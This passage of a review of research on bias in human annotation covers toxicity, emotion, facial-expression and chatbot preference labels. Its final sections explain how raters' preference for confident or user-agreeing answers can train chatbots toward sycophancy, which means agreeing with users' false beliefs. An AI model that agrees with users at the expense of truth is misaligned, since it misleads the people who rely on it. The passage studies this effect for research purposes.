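| | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Second, five raters per tweet | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| | None of these | 53,851 | −0.307 |

No single word produced the main correlations. When the researchers removed all the tweets that contained a given word, almost every correlation stayed about the same. The exception was the label "hateful", whose correlation fell to 0.047 without the tweets that used the dialect's spelling of the n-word.

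These correlations do not prove that the raters were wrong. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that testing this would take a deep understanding of each group's norms. Even if the assumption is true of tweets in general, it could be false of these collections. The first collection came from searching Twitter for terms from a list of hate-speech vocabulary, and raters called 77% of the results offensive. Such a search may well find different kinds of tweets in different dialects.

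Models reproduce the pattern. A classifier trained on the first collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports similar results for classifiers trained on five datasets. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 language models rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard English.

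### Telling raters the dialect or the author's likely race

To find out whether missing information was part of the cause, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets from the two collections. Three separate groups of raters gave five ratings per tweet each. The first group, of 110 people, saw only the tweet. The second, of 143, also saw which dialect a program had detected, with a note that dialect is a clue to the author's race. The third, of 81, saw the author's likely race. About three quarters of the raters were White. They said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, and the researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The results are for the tweets in African American English:

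| What raters saw | Offensive to anyone: "yes" | Mean score | Offensive to you: "yes" | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

All the reductions in the mean were statistically significant except the effect of the dialect note on "offensive to you". A change of this size can easily reverse a merged label. If 55% of raters would call a tweet offensive without the note and 44% with it, the chance that at least three of five raters call it offensive falls from 59% to 39%.

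However, besides identifying the dialect, the notes explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, and gave two examples that are harmless in African American English. The instructions also warned that people whose answers were far from what the researchers were looking for might get less work in future batches. Raters therefore had a reason to follow the hint even if it did not change their minds. Sap and colleagues add that some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. They report the effect only for tweets in African American English, so it is unclear whether a note about any author would have made raters more lenient.

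Each group consisted of different people, so no rater reconsidered a label. The experiment shows that average ratings fall when raters receive this information and advice, but not that the raters who called a tweet offensive would have changed their label.

### Racist beliefs and the race of the rater

A simple demographic explanation would be that White raters misjudge the dialect because they do not speak it. If so, Black raters should find the same posts less offensive, and a requester could fix the labels by hiring more Black raters.

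*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 641 US raters, of whom 85% were White and 13% Black. Everyone rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were, without a definition of either word. Five posts were in African American English, five contained swearing, and five expressed prejudice against Black people, for example by stating a preference against Black doctors. The raters then answered questions about their attitudes, including items from an established scale that measures racist beliefs through resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

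| Characteristic of the rater | Prejudiced posts, rated offensive | Prejudiced posts, rated racist | Dialect posts, rated racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | no clear relation |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | no clear relation |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |

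The paper's abstract mentions two effects of racist beliefs together, lower ratings for prejudiced posts and higher ratings for dialect posts, but they differ greatly in size. Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in racism ratings for the prejudiced posts and less than 1% for the dialect posts. No attitude in the study clearly predicted offensiveness ratings for the dialect posts.

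Race mattered much less than beliefs. Black raters scored the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and White raters 3.59, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.10. On the dialect posts, the two groups differed by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant. With only about 83 Black raters, the margin of error is about 0.23 either way, so a modest difference remains possible. The dialect posts also contained no swearing or slurs, the words an insensitive reader would be most likely to misjudge. Raters in the 2019 experiment had often seen such words.

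A second study, which included them, had 173 people rate 571 posts. Each post got ratings from two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters. Conservatives and people with traditional values rated posts in African American English as more offensive than other raters did. The rater's race again made no clear difference. The strongest relation was for posts with the dialect's spelling of the n-word, which conservatives rated as considerably more racist than other raters did. The effect of politics on these ratings was more than twice its effect on racism ratings of dialect posts in general.

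These results cast doubt on the simple demographic explanation. A requester who balances a pool by race may still recruit people with much the same beliefs. But the results do not rule out an error that both groups share, because comparing two groups can reveal only the errors that one makes more often than the other. Black and White raters saw the same posts without knowing who had written them, so both may have made the same wrong guesses about the author. Sap and colleagues also point out that attitudes to the dialect vary among Black Americans and that many other people now use it online.

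### Stereotypes about the people a post attacks

Raters' opinions of a post's target can also affect how they label it. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, studied this at three stages, beginning with individual raters. For each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, the researchers used seven posts from the social network Gab that mentioned the group and had divided earlier raters. The new raters, 857 US adults split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, first rated a typical member of each group on eight-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness into a warmth score and used the intelligence rating as the competence score. The raters then decided which posts were hate speech, defined as language intended to attack a group's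 dignity by inciting violence or hatred.

Raters labelled 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point of competence they gave it, or about 23% more over the seven steps from the bottom of the scale to the top. A Rasch model, which estimates how readily each rater applies a label, gave the same result. Warmth ratings had no clear effect. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to attacks on groups they do not respect.

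In the second stage, the researchers examined the merged labels of the full collection from which those posts came. Eighteen trained psychology students had labelled its 27,665 posts, with at least three students per post. Nobody had asked the students about stereotypes, so the researchers measured how closely each group's name was related to words for competence in a language model trained on Wikipedia. Among the 5,535 posts that mentioned a group, the effect was reversed. The majority label was more likely to be hate speech when the group's name was less closely related to competence. The students also disagreed more about such posts.

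The change of direction has at least two possible causes. The students had learned about the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups, and most were young, educated and liberal, so they may have been especially alert to attacks on these groups. But Gab users may also attack these groups more often. The first study used the same number of posts for every group, while the full collection contained whatever users wrote. If the groups people look down on are also the usual targets of hate, the correlation would appear even if every label were correct. Only the first study, in which everyone judged the same posts, shows that stereotypes predict how raters label.

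The researchers trained three types of classifier on the collection. All three flagged more harmless posts as hateful when the posts were about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent, but there was no consistent pattern in the hateful posts they missed. The students' majority vote determined which posts counted as harmless or hateful, so the test could not detect errors that most of the students had made.

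### Groups within one country

Several other studies directly compare the labels of different groups. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, analysed Wikipedia comments, each labelled by about ten people. On comments that both groups had seen, native English speakers gave the label "toxic" 16.9% of the time and non-native speakers 11.8%. The figures were 16.4% for women and 12.1% for men; for people over 30 and younger people, they were 15.1% and 12.5%. Native speakers, women and people over 30 also gave the labels "personal attack" and "aggressive" more often than their counterparts.

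Native speakers may recognise insults that others miss, or they may have a stricter standard. We can't tell which from the labels alone. To measure bias, Liu and colleagues used the majority vote as the truth, which makes the habits of the largest group look like accuracy. They also built an aggregation method that estimates each rater's habits partly from their age, gender, education and language. On meeting transcripts, it recovered 82.5% of the available gold labels, compared with 82.3% for an existing method that ignored group membership and 78.6% for majority vote.

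Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited raters by identity instead of grouping them afterwards. One pool consisted of African Americans, another of LGBTQ people and a third of people who were neither. All three labelled the same comments, many of which mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people. A recruitment firm admitted only raters who answered at least 75% of test questions correctly. The researchers kept ambiguous comments about the two groups out of this test so that it would not select raters who already shared their view of such comments. Raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments related to identity.

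This result is compatible with finding no racial difference in how raters judged dialect posts, because Goyal and colleagues studied comments about a group, not posts written in a group's dialect. Sap and colleagues had also found that Black and White raters differed on posts that expressed prejudice.

In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) used 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour to test whether the rater's race changed which kinds of wording predicted a high hate score. The effect was statistically significant but small, explaining only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for wording and a general difference between the groups. White raters seemed to respond more to explicit words of attack, and raters of colour to material that depended on context. The researchers call these themes exploratory because they changed with the language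 model used to represent the words. Their analysis also treated all the ratings as independent, although the same people and comments appear repeatedly.

Members of a community may also disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. They recruited 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and female raters through organisations for AI researchers, and each person judged 100 texts containing a slur against their own community. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay men and 0.21 for the one against women. With six to nine people per slur, these figures are rough, and the raters were hardly typical of their communities. Still, they had the background that requesters look for when they hire members of the targeted group, and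 they did not share a common standard.

### Safety ratings across cultures

The studies described so far drew mainly on raters in the United States. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reviewed 1,062 candidate datasets and found eight datasets of safety, toxicity and similar judgements that recorded both where raters came from and their demographic characteristics. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe, using a map based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values.

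Some raters are stricter than others on every item. Saakyan and colleagues measured how much of this variation they could explain by age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and how much more by adding cultural zone.

| What raters judged | Explained by demographics | Explained by adding cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI-generated images | 8.9% | nothing |
| Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.5% |
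| Safety of their own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Safety of other people's chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 6.5% |
| Hate speech | 10.5% (not significant) | 2.1% (not significant) |
| Offensive posts | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Toxic posts | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Severity of harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Culture improved the predictions significantly in six of the eight datasets. In one of the two newest datasets, both from 2025, adding the cultural zone explained no further variation in the safety ratings of AI-generated images, perhaps because the raters all lived in Britain or the United States and their ethnicity already reflected much of their background. Culture had its largest effect in the other, which covered stereotypes in images, but raters from each culture had judged a different set of images, which may account for some of the difference. In most rows, demographics and culture together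 leave around nine tenths of the variation between raters unexplained. A person's country therefore predicts their labels only weakly, much as race did in the American studies.

Small average differences can still change the labels of particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants, according to whether a country's values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. They then looked for items that exactly one quadrant would call unsafe. If k of a quadrant's n raters call an item unsafe, the method treats the true share of such people in the quadrant as uncertain, with a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and computes the probability H that this share is above one half. The probability that only quadrant q finds the item unsafe is then

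S = H_q × ∏ (1 − H_r),

where the product runs over the other quadrants r. An item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5.

One such item was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The formula gives S = 0.984 × 0.998 = 0.98. In four of the larger datasets, between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive. A crowd without raters from the one quadrant that objected would label these items safe, however large it was. In three of the four datasets, the objections came mostly from countries with traditional, survival-focused values.

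The estimate of about 10% is probably too high. If an item divided people evenly in every culture and three raters from each of two quadrants judged it, it would count as culturally sensitive 22% of the time by chance alone. Most items divide people less evenly, but chance must account for some of the flagged ones. Saakyan and colleagues also generally counted any rating short of "completely safe" as unsafe when raters used a scale. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7 for S, the share of sensitive items falls to about 3%.

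### Mistakes or differences in what offends

Sap and colleagues describe high toxicity ratings for African American English as incorrect. They recommend using raters who speak the dialect or understand that its expressions are not inherently toxic, or telling raters this in a note. The reasoning is that raters lack a relevant fact, such as what an expression means or who is using it, and would judge differently if they knew it. Chance and colleagues instead regard disagreement about slurs as a normal result of people's different lives. Saakyan and colleagues likewise treat differences between raters as information, which merging their ratings into one label discards.

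The case for error is convincing when raters misunderstand the words, such as by reading "his ass" as an insult. There is a little direct evidence that raters have this problem. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), a rater who had worked without detailed criteria reported difficulty understanding much of the African American English accurately. Raters who had criteria felt more confident, but one of them said the dialect hardly mattered because a phrase counted as aggressive if some people saw it that way.

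The right label for a post can also depend on who wrote it. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) had raters judge posts with slurs once as if the author belonged to the targeted group and once as if the author did not. The raters agreed on 83% of the posts in the first case and 69.5% in the second. If the label depends on the author, a rater who sees only the text has to guess, and many raters may guess the same way.

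The priming experiment supports this reading less clearly than its large effect suggests. Its main question was whether a tweet could be offensive to anyone. A tweet could still offend someone even if its author is probably Black, so the raters who answered "yes" without the note may have been right. Those who saw the note may have taken the question to mean whether the tweet deserved to be called offensive. The question about the rater's own reaction is a better test. Telling raters the author's likely race lowered those ratings, which suggests that some people's reactions had depended on a guess about the author.

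The first study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues provides evidence of error that does not depend on raters changing their minds. It gave all the raters a definition of hate speech that does not refer to the targeted group's intelligence. If two raters disagree about a post only because they hold different views of the group's intelligence, at least one of them has misapplied the definition, though the study cannot show which. This reasoning does not apply to the reactions to prejudiced posts in *Annotators with Attitudes*, which asked raters for their opinions and gave them no definition to misapply.

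Other findings are easier to explain as differences in what offends people. Knowing more facts would probably not have made the eight secular raters object to the comment about the Catholic Church, or the five traditional ones accept it. Chance and colleagues asked their raters whether they would report a text if its author belonged to their community, and whether they would if the author did not. Agreement was 0.18 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, so specifying the author did not lead to a consensus. The much higher agreement in the 2024 study may be because raters were asked whether a post was harmful, not whether they would report it.

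None of these studies had raters reconsider their labels after learning what an expression meant or who had written it. Such a test would have to supply these facts without telling raters which words are harmless, as the notes in the priming experiment did. A requester could also ask raters whether speakers of the dialect would take a post as an insult, and check the answers with speakers. This would probably work for "I saw his ass yesterday", but even speakers might disagree about the n-word.

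## Sentiment and emotion labels: age, culture and language

The writer of a post could often say whether a label describing their feeling is right, but requesters can seldom ask, so raters have to infer the feeling from the text. A label such as "positive" can refer to the writer's feeling, a reader's reaction or the tone of the words. Suppose a football fan posts "Our rivals lost again, what a tragedy." The writer is delighted, the words are gloomy, and a supporter of the other team would be annoyed. If the instructions ask only for the "sentiment" and most raters go by the words, the majority will call the post negative, which matches its tone but not what the writer felt.

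### Age bias in tools and in raters

Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, measured bias in sentiment analysis programs, not in raters. They took 121 sentences containing the word "old" from a community of older bloggers, replaced "old" with "young", and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. The odds of a positive score rather than a neutral one were 66% higher for "young". This figure mainly describes tools that add up scores from a word list. For tools trained on labelled text, the coefficients in the same analysis combine to an odds ratio of 1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98, which means no advantage for "young". However, one of these trained tools showed a bias when tested separately.

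The researchers also trained their own classifier on more than a million tweets. It was 13 to 14% more likely to label a sentence positive when "young" replaced "old". After they removed the 13,781 training tweets that contained either word, the difference fell to about 1%. A program had labelled the training tweets by their emoticons, so the bias came from how people on Twitter wrote rather than from raters' mistakes.

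*Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (Ding, You and colleagues, 2022) used 500 short clips of people talking to a camera, taken from MOSEI, a widely used sentiment dataset. US raters scored each speaker's attitude from −3 to +3 and were told to judge the speaker and leave out their own opinions. Of the 1,034 participants, the researchers kept 886, who had each rated 30 items. Some items were full clips, and others contained only the words, the sound or the picture.

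Older raters gave more positive scores, by 0.0045 points per year of age, so two raters 40 years apart would differ by about 0.18 points on average, on a scale that spans six points. Gender shifted scores by 0.066 points, and ethnicity alone had no significant effect. A shift of 0.18 points could change the label of a nearly neutral clip, but it would rarely turn a clearly negative one positive.

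The paper's headline result is larger. Ding and colleagues tested three sentiment models against labels from imaginary crowds. They chose each crowd's mix of ages and genders so that its labels would match MOSEI's original labels as closely or as poorly as possible. One model's accuracy fell from 77.8% with the best match to 72.9% with the worst. However, the researchers divided the raters into 16 groups, and each clip had only about 13 ratings, so many groups had one rater or none for a given clip. A crowd that gives most of its weight to a few such groups will produce noisy labels even if those groups don't rate differently from the others. When the researchers weighted the groups to match the US population, each model's accuracy was within 1.2 points of its accuracy with the best match.

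The same caution applies to gender. Women's average scores correlated with the original labels at 0.76, compared with 0.60 for everyone else's. But women supplied 73% of the ratings, and an average over more raters is more precise. By a rough calculation, this explains between a third and a half of the gap. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* reports mostly no significant differences between male and female raters on the language tasks it covers.

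Differences between individuals seem to matter more than differences between groups. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, analysed 59,240 sentiment labels from 1,481 raters, part of a dataset that Díaz and colleagues had released. Around a third of the raters had a chance-corrected agreement below 0.3 with the majority vote. Average agreement was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, while gender and politics had no significant effect. The racial difference is uncertain because the reported test implies about 2,390 observations, more than the number of raters. With one observation per rater, a gap of this size would probably not be significant. The analysis also did not compare raters by age, which had prompted the original study.

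### GoEmotions and readers from another country

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents 58,009 Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions and a neutral category. The 82 raters were all native English speakers from India, while Reddit's users are disproportionately young men. Raters had to identify the emotions that the writer expressed, using a definition and a few examples of each emotion. They did not see who had written a comment or which Reddit community it came from.

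Demszky and colleagues had three raters label each comment, and added two more only if no two of the first three chose the same emotion. Suppose a commenter calls a guitar solo "sick", meaning excellent, and 60% of the pool would read this as disgust. At least two of the three raters would then choose disgust 65% of the time, and no more raters would be added. For their own models, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen, which would also remove the correct label if only one rater knew the slang.

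The paper's main evidence of label quality has the same limitation. For each rater, the researchers looked for patterns in the other raters' labels and tested whether that rater's labels followed them. All 27 patterns passed. This shows that raters distinguished between emotions consistently, but the patterns could also pass if raters misunderstood a phrase in the same way. To defend its choice of raters, the paper cites a finding that Indian and US English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. That finding concerns tone of voice, so it is little evidence that the raters understood written slang. Demszky and colleagues list the raters' shared background among the dataset's possible biases.

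*Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an analysis by Yang and others, who found that more of the labels fit a comment when its context is missing. A rater who cannot see that a comment comes from a forum for football fans may be unable to recognise a joke. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) finds that GoEmotions raters differ in how many labels they tend to give, a personal habit that other raters can offset. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that 27 of the 82 raters agreed poorly with the majority about disgust, so the raters did not see every emotion the same way despite sharing a nationality and language.

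*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) comes closest to correcting shared errors. Its researchers used a language model to help revise suspicious labels on 31 GoEmotions training comments, and a classifier trained on the revised data scored very slightly higher on GoEmotions' own test comments. The same pool of raters labeled those test comments, so correcting a mistake common to the whole pool could have lowered the score.

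The way the dataset was made gives good reason to expect that the raters misread some slang and idiom. None of these studies measured how often they did, and no peer-reviewed recheck of that question seems to exist.

### Smiles on men's and women's faces

Photographs of faces allow a partial check, because software can measure what the facial muscles are doing. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used a standard coding system in which a happy expression consists of raised cheeks and lip corners pulled up. They call labels unbiased if the gender of the face makes no difference once these movements are fixed:

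P(happy | movements, man) = P(happy | movements, woman).

A program detected the movements in five collections of photographs. Two of the collections came from laboratories, where people posed set expressions, and three came from the web. The table gives the share of faces labeled "happy".

| Collection | Both movements: men | Both movements: women | Lip corners only: men | Lip corners only: women |
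|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% | – | – |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% | 38.3% | 48.7% |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% | 66.3% | 77.0% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% | 82.2% | 86.8% |
| AffectNet (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% | 60.8% | 72.5% |

All the differences in the web collections were statistically significant, and none in the laboratory collections were. For anger, the difference in the web collections was reversed, with men more likely to receive the label. The difference persisted in RAF-DB even though about 40 people had labelled each image. Chen and Joo attribute the contrast with the laboratory collections to expert vetting. Small samples probably also contribute, since the ten-point gap for lip corners in the Chicago collection is as large as most of the gaps in the web collections.

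The detector also makes mistakes. Chen and Joo compared it with expert coding of 24,600 images and found it equally accurate for both genders, at about 86% for the cheeks and 89% for the lips. They conclude that any remaining gender difference must come from the labels, but this does not follow if women in the photographs smile more often. If the detector's misses and false alarms are equally common, its scores on the expert-coded images imply that about 43% of the women and 33% of the men were pulling up their lip corners. They also imply that 87% of the smiles it detected on women were real, compared with 83% on men. Raters who labelled every real smile correctly would still produce a gap of about four points.

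When lip movement was the only measure, the gaps in the web collections were seven to nine points. Detector error could therefore explain about half of the difference, or more if the web collections contain an even larger surplus of smiling women. Chen and Joo also cite psychological experiments in which observers saw women's faces as happier than men's when the smiles were equally intense. So the raters' bias is probably real, but smaller than the table suggests.

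Chen and Joo trained a classifier on the ExpW labels and tested it on laboratory images of faces, in which 36% of each gender were happy. It classified 39% of the women and 33% of the men as happy. They then changed enough training labels that women and men with the same combination of facial movements were labelled happy equally often, and trained a second classifier. The difference almost disappeared. The second classifier also learned from a more balanced selection of images, so the new labels may not explain all of the improvement.

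### What people expect a ball to look like

Culture can also affect how people recognise ordinary objects. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) showed Mechanical Turk raters images made from random noise and asked whether they could see a particular object. To make each image, a program took random values for the features that image-recognition software uses and turned them into a blurry picture. Subtracting the average features of the "no" images from those of the "yes" images gives a rough picture of what raters were looking for. With enough answers, this method produced a recognisable car, even though the noise contained no cars.

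When the researchers asked for sports balls and grouped raters by country, the Indian raters' picture showed a red ball and the American raters' picture showed an orange or brown one. Vondrick and colleagues suggest that the Indians were thinking of cricket and the Americans of basketball or American football. That guess is plausible, but the researchers did not ask the raters which sport they had in mind.

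Every "yes" in this experiment was a mistake, and within each country the mistakes tended to involve the same colour. A rater's expectations would hardly matter on a clear photograph, but a pool of raters from a single country could miss the same unfamiliar objects in a blurred one.

### Asking the same question in several countries

*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked people in six countries, in their own languages, how they would feel in the same 400 situations. At least five raters per country labeled each situation as joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. The majority labels of Germany and India matched on only 29% of the situations. The United Arab Emirates matched Ethiopia and Germany on 55% each, the highest agreement between any two countries. For not tipping a waiter, the majority label was guilt in the United States and neutral in Germany.

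These raters were describing their own feelings, so the differences between countries are not errors. The percentages exaggerate how much cultures differ in general, because Belay and colleagues looked for situations that would divide the countries. They also did not have a second panel from any country label the same situations, so the percentages don't separate differences between countries from the disagreement that would sometimes occur between two panels of five Germans.

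For *GlobalMood* (2025), 1,741 people rated how well 15-second music excerpts conveyed various emotions, using terms in five languages. Raters from the same country agreed considerably more about "happy" than raters from different countries did, although psychologists often treat happiness as a universal emotion. Part of the gap may come from translation, because "happy" and its dictionary equivalents do not necessarily cover the same range of moods. Celen, van Rijn and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (2025) by letting participants in Brazil, the United States and South Korea supply their own emotion terms before others rated the songs.

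*Tears or Cheers?* (2026) is a collection of emotion labels in several languages. Two additional native speakers per language relabelled a sample and largely agreed with the existing labels. This agreement does not rule out that the raters misread foreigners in the same way.

The German and Indian answers in *CULEMO* give some reason to worry about a dataset like GoEmotions, in which one country's raters judge writers from elsewhere. But people who would feel differently in a situation may still recognise what another person feels. To test this, researchers would need comments whose writers recorded their own emotions at the time, labelled by raters from both countries.

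## Preference labels: length, confidence and agreement with the user

Companies that train chatbots on human preferences ask raters to compare answers. A rater reads a question or a whole conversation, sees two possible answers from AI models and picks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual screens. Some offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a tie in the middle, but training commonly reduces the response to a winner and a loser. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score r. Under the widely used Bradley-Terry formula,

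P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores. If many raters share a shortcut, such as trusting answers that sound confident, the chatbot learns to give that kind of answer.

Preference pairs seldom have gold labels. Both answers may be right or both wrong, and the label records only which one the rater preferred. Researchers therefore test whether a feature irrelevant to the stated criterion changes the rater's choice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if an answer's expected true quality does not depend on it once the question and the answer's other features are fixed.

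That test needs a criterion, and many projects only ask raters which answer is better. A rater who picks a bulleted list because it is easier to read has made no mistake by that standard. But it is an error if a rater asked to find false statements misses some because the answer is confidently worded.

### Confident answers and missed factual errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the second kind of test. They had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to vary the style. Each instruction asked for one of four styles: authoritative and persuasive, cautious and uncertain, simple, or complex. The models also wrote some texts without a style instruction.

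The experiment covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group of raters scored overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The second group had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

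| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to the crowd | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The crowd reported factual errors about a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the researchers found them about twice as often in assertive answers. The researchers' percentages correspond to only 14 of 57 assertive answers and 6 of 48 cautious ones, so chance could account for the difference they found. The evidence against the crowd's ratings does not depend on that difference, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be false, yet the crowd reported more errors in them. The crowd also reported less often that assertive answers misrepresented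 the request. Complex language barely affected how many factual errors the crowd reported.

Part of the gap between the crowd and the researchers probably comes from merging the labels. In the paper's basic procedure, four raters marked each answer and the most common verdict counted, with a tie scored as half an error. If each rater independently caught 30% of the errors and raised no false alarms, the merged labels would contain 22% of them. The actual ratio was similar for answers without a style instruction, where the crowd reported 4.3% and the researchers 20.3%, a ratio of 21%.

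The raters' agreement did little to reveal these errors, because raters who all overlook the same false statement still agree with each other. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues measured chance-corrected agreement of 0.64, which they describe as good, on whether an answer contained a factual error.

The earlier experiment also suggests how tone might affect judgements about facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. These answers were off topic but no more likely to be false, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still reported more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their ratings of individual qualities. If so, a requester can't isolate accuracy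 just by asking about it separately.

Raters who gave only an overall score paid even less attention to accuracy. In a regression of these scores on the error marks, refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Overall quality also correlated with assertiveness (0.68). The researchers caution that the causation could run either way, because a good answer may come across as more assertive. The low scores for cautious answers are also ambiguous, because the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

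### A definition of bias towards the user

Users often reveal what they believe when they ask a question, and an answer can please them by agreeing. Researchers call this sycophancy when the chatbot agrees at the expense of truth or sound judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define the corresponding bias in raters. For a question x in which the user expresses a false belief, they consider only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the bias is

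B(x) = average of ln[P / (1 − P)] over these pairs.

A positive value means that raters lean towards the user's stance, whatever it is. If one user claims coffee stunts children's growth and another claims it makes them taller, biased raters favour responses that agree with the user in both conversations. Collecting questions from people with opposite views therefore does not cancel the bias.

The logarithm gives extra weight to lopsided votes. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine pairs and 1% prefer it in a tenth, the agreeing answers get 54% of the votes overall, but B is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model that reproduces such preferences exactly will, on average, score agreement above correction if and only if B is positive.

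Even a slight preference among raters for answers that agree with the user can have a large effect after training. In an idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in every pair, which makes its score 0.2 higher. At β = 5, a chatbot that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would agree with about 41% afterwards. Real training only approximates this formula, and a reward model may not reproduce the preferences it learned from.

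Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor answers that agree with the user. A rater may know that the user is wrong but find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive, or may share the user's misconception and believe the false answer. Instructions that put accuracy above kindness might help with the first problem, while the second calls for raters who know the subject or have time to look it up. Lambert adds that the people running a project often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters.

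### Evidence from existing choices and from misconceptions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in data that Anthropic had collected to train its chatbot. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted the model

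P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ)),

where φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ shows how strongly the feature predicts raters' choices when the others are held constant. On pairs left out of the fitting, the model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

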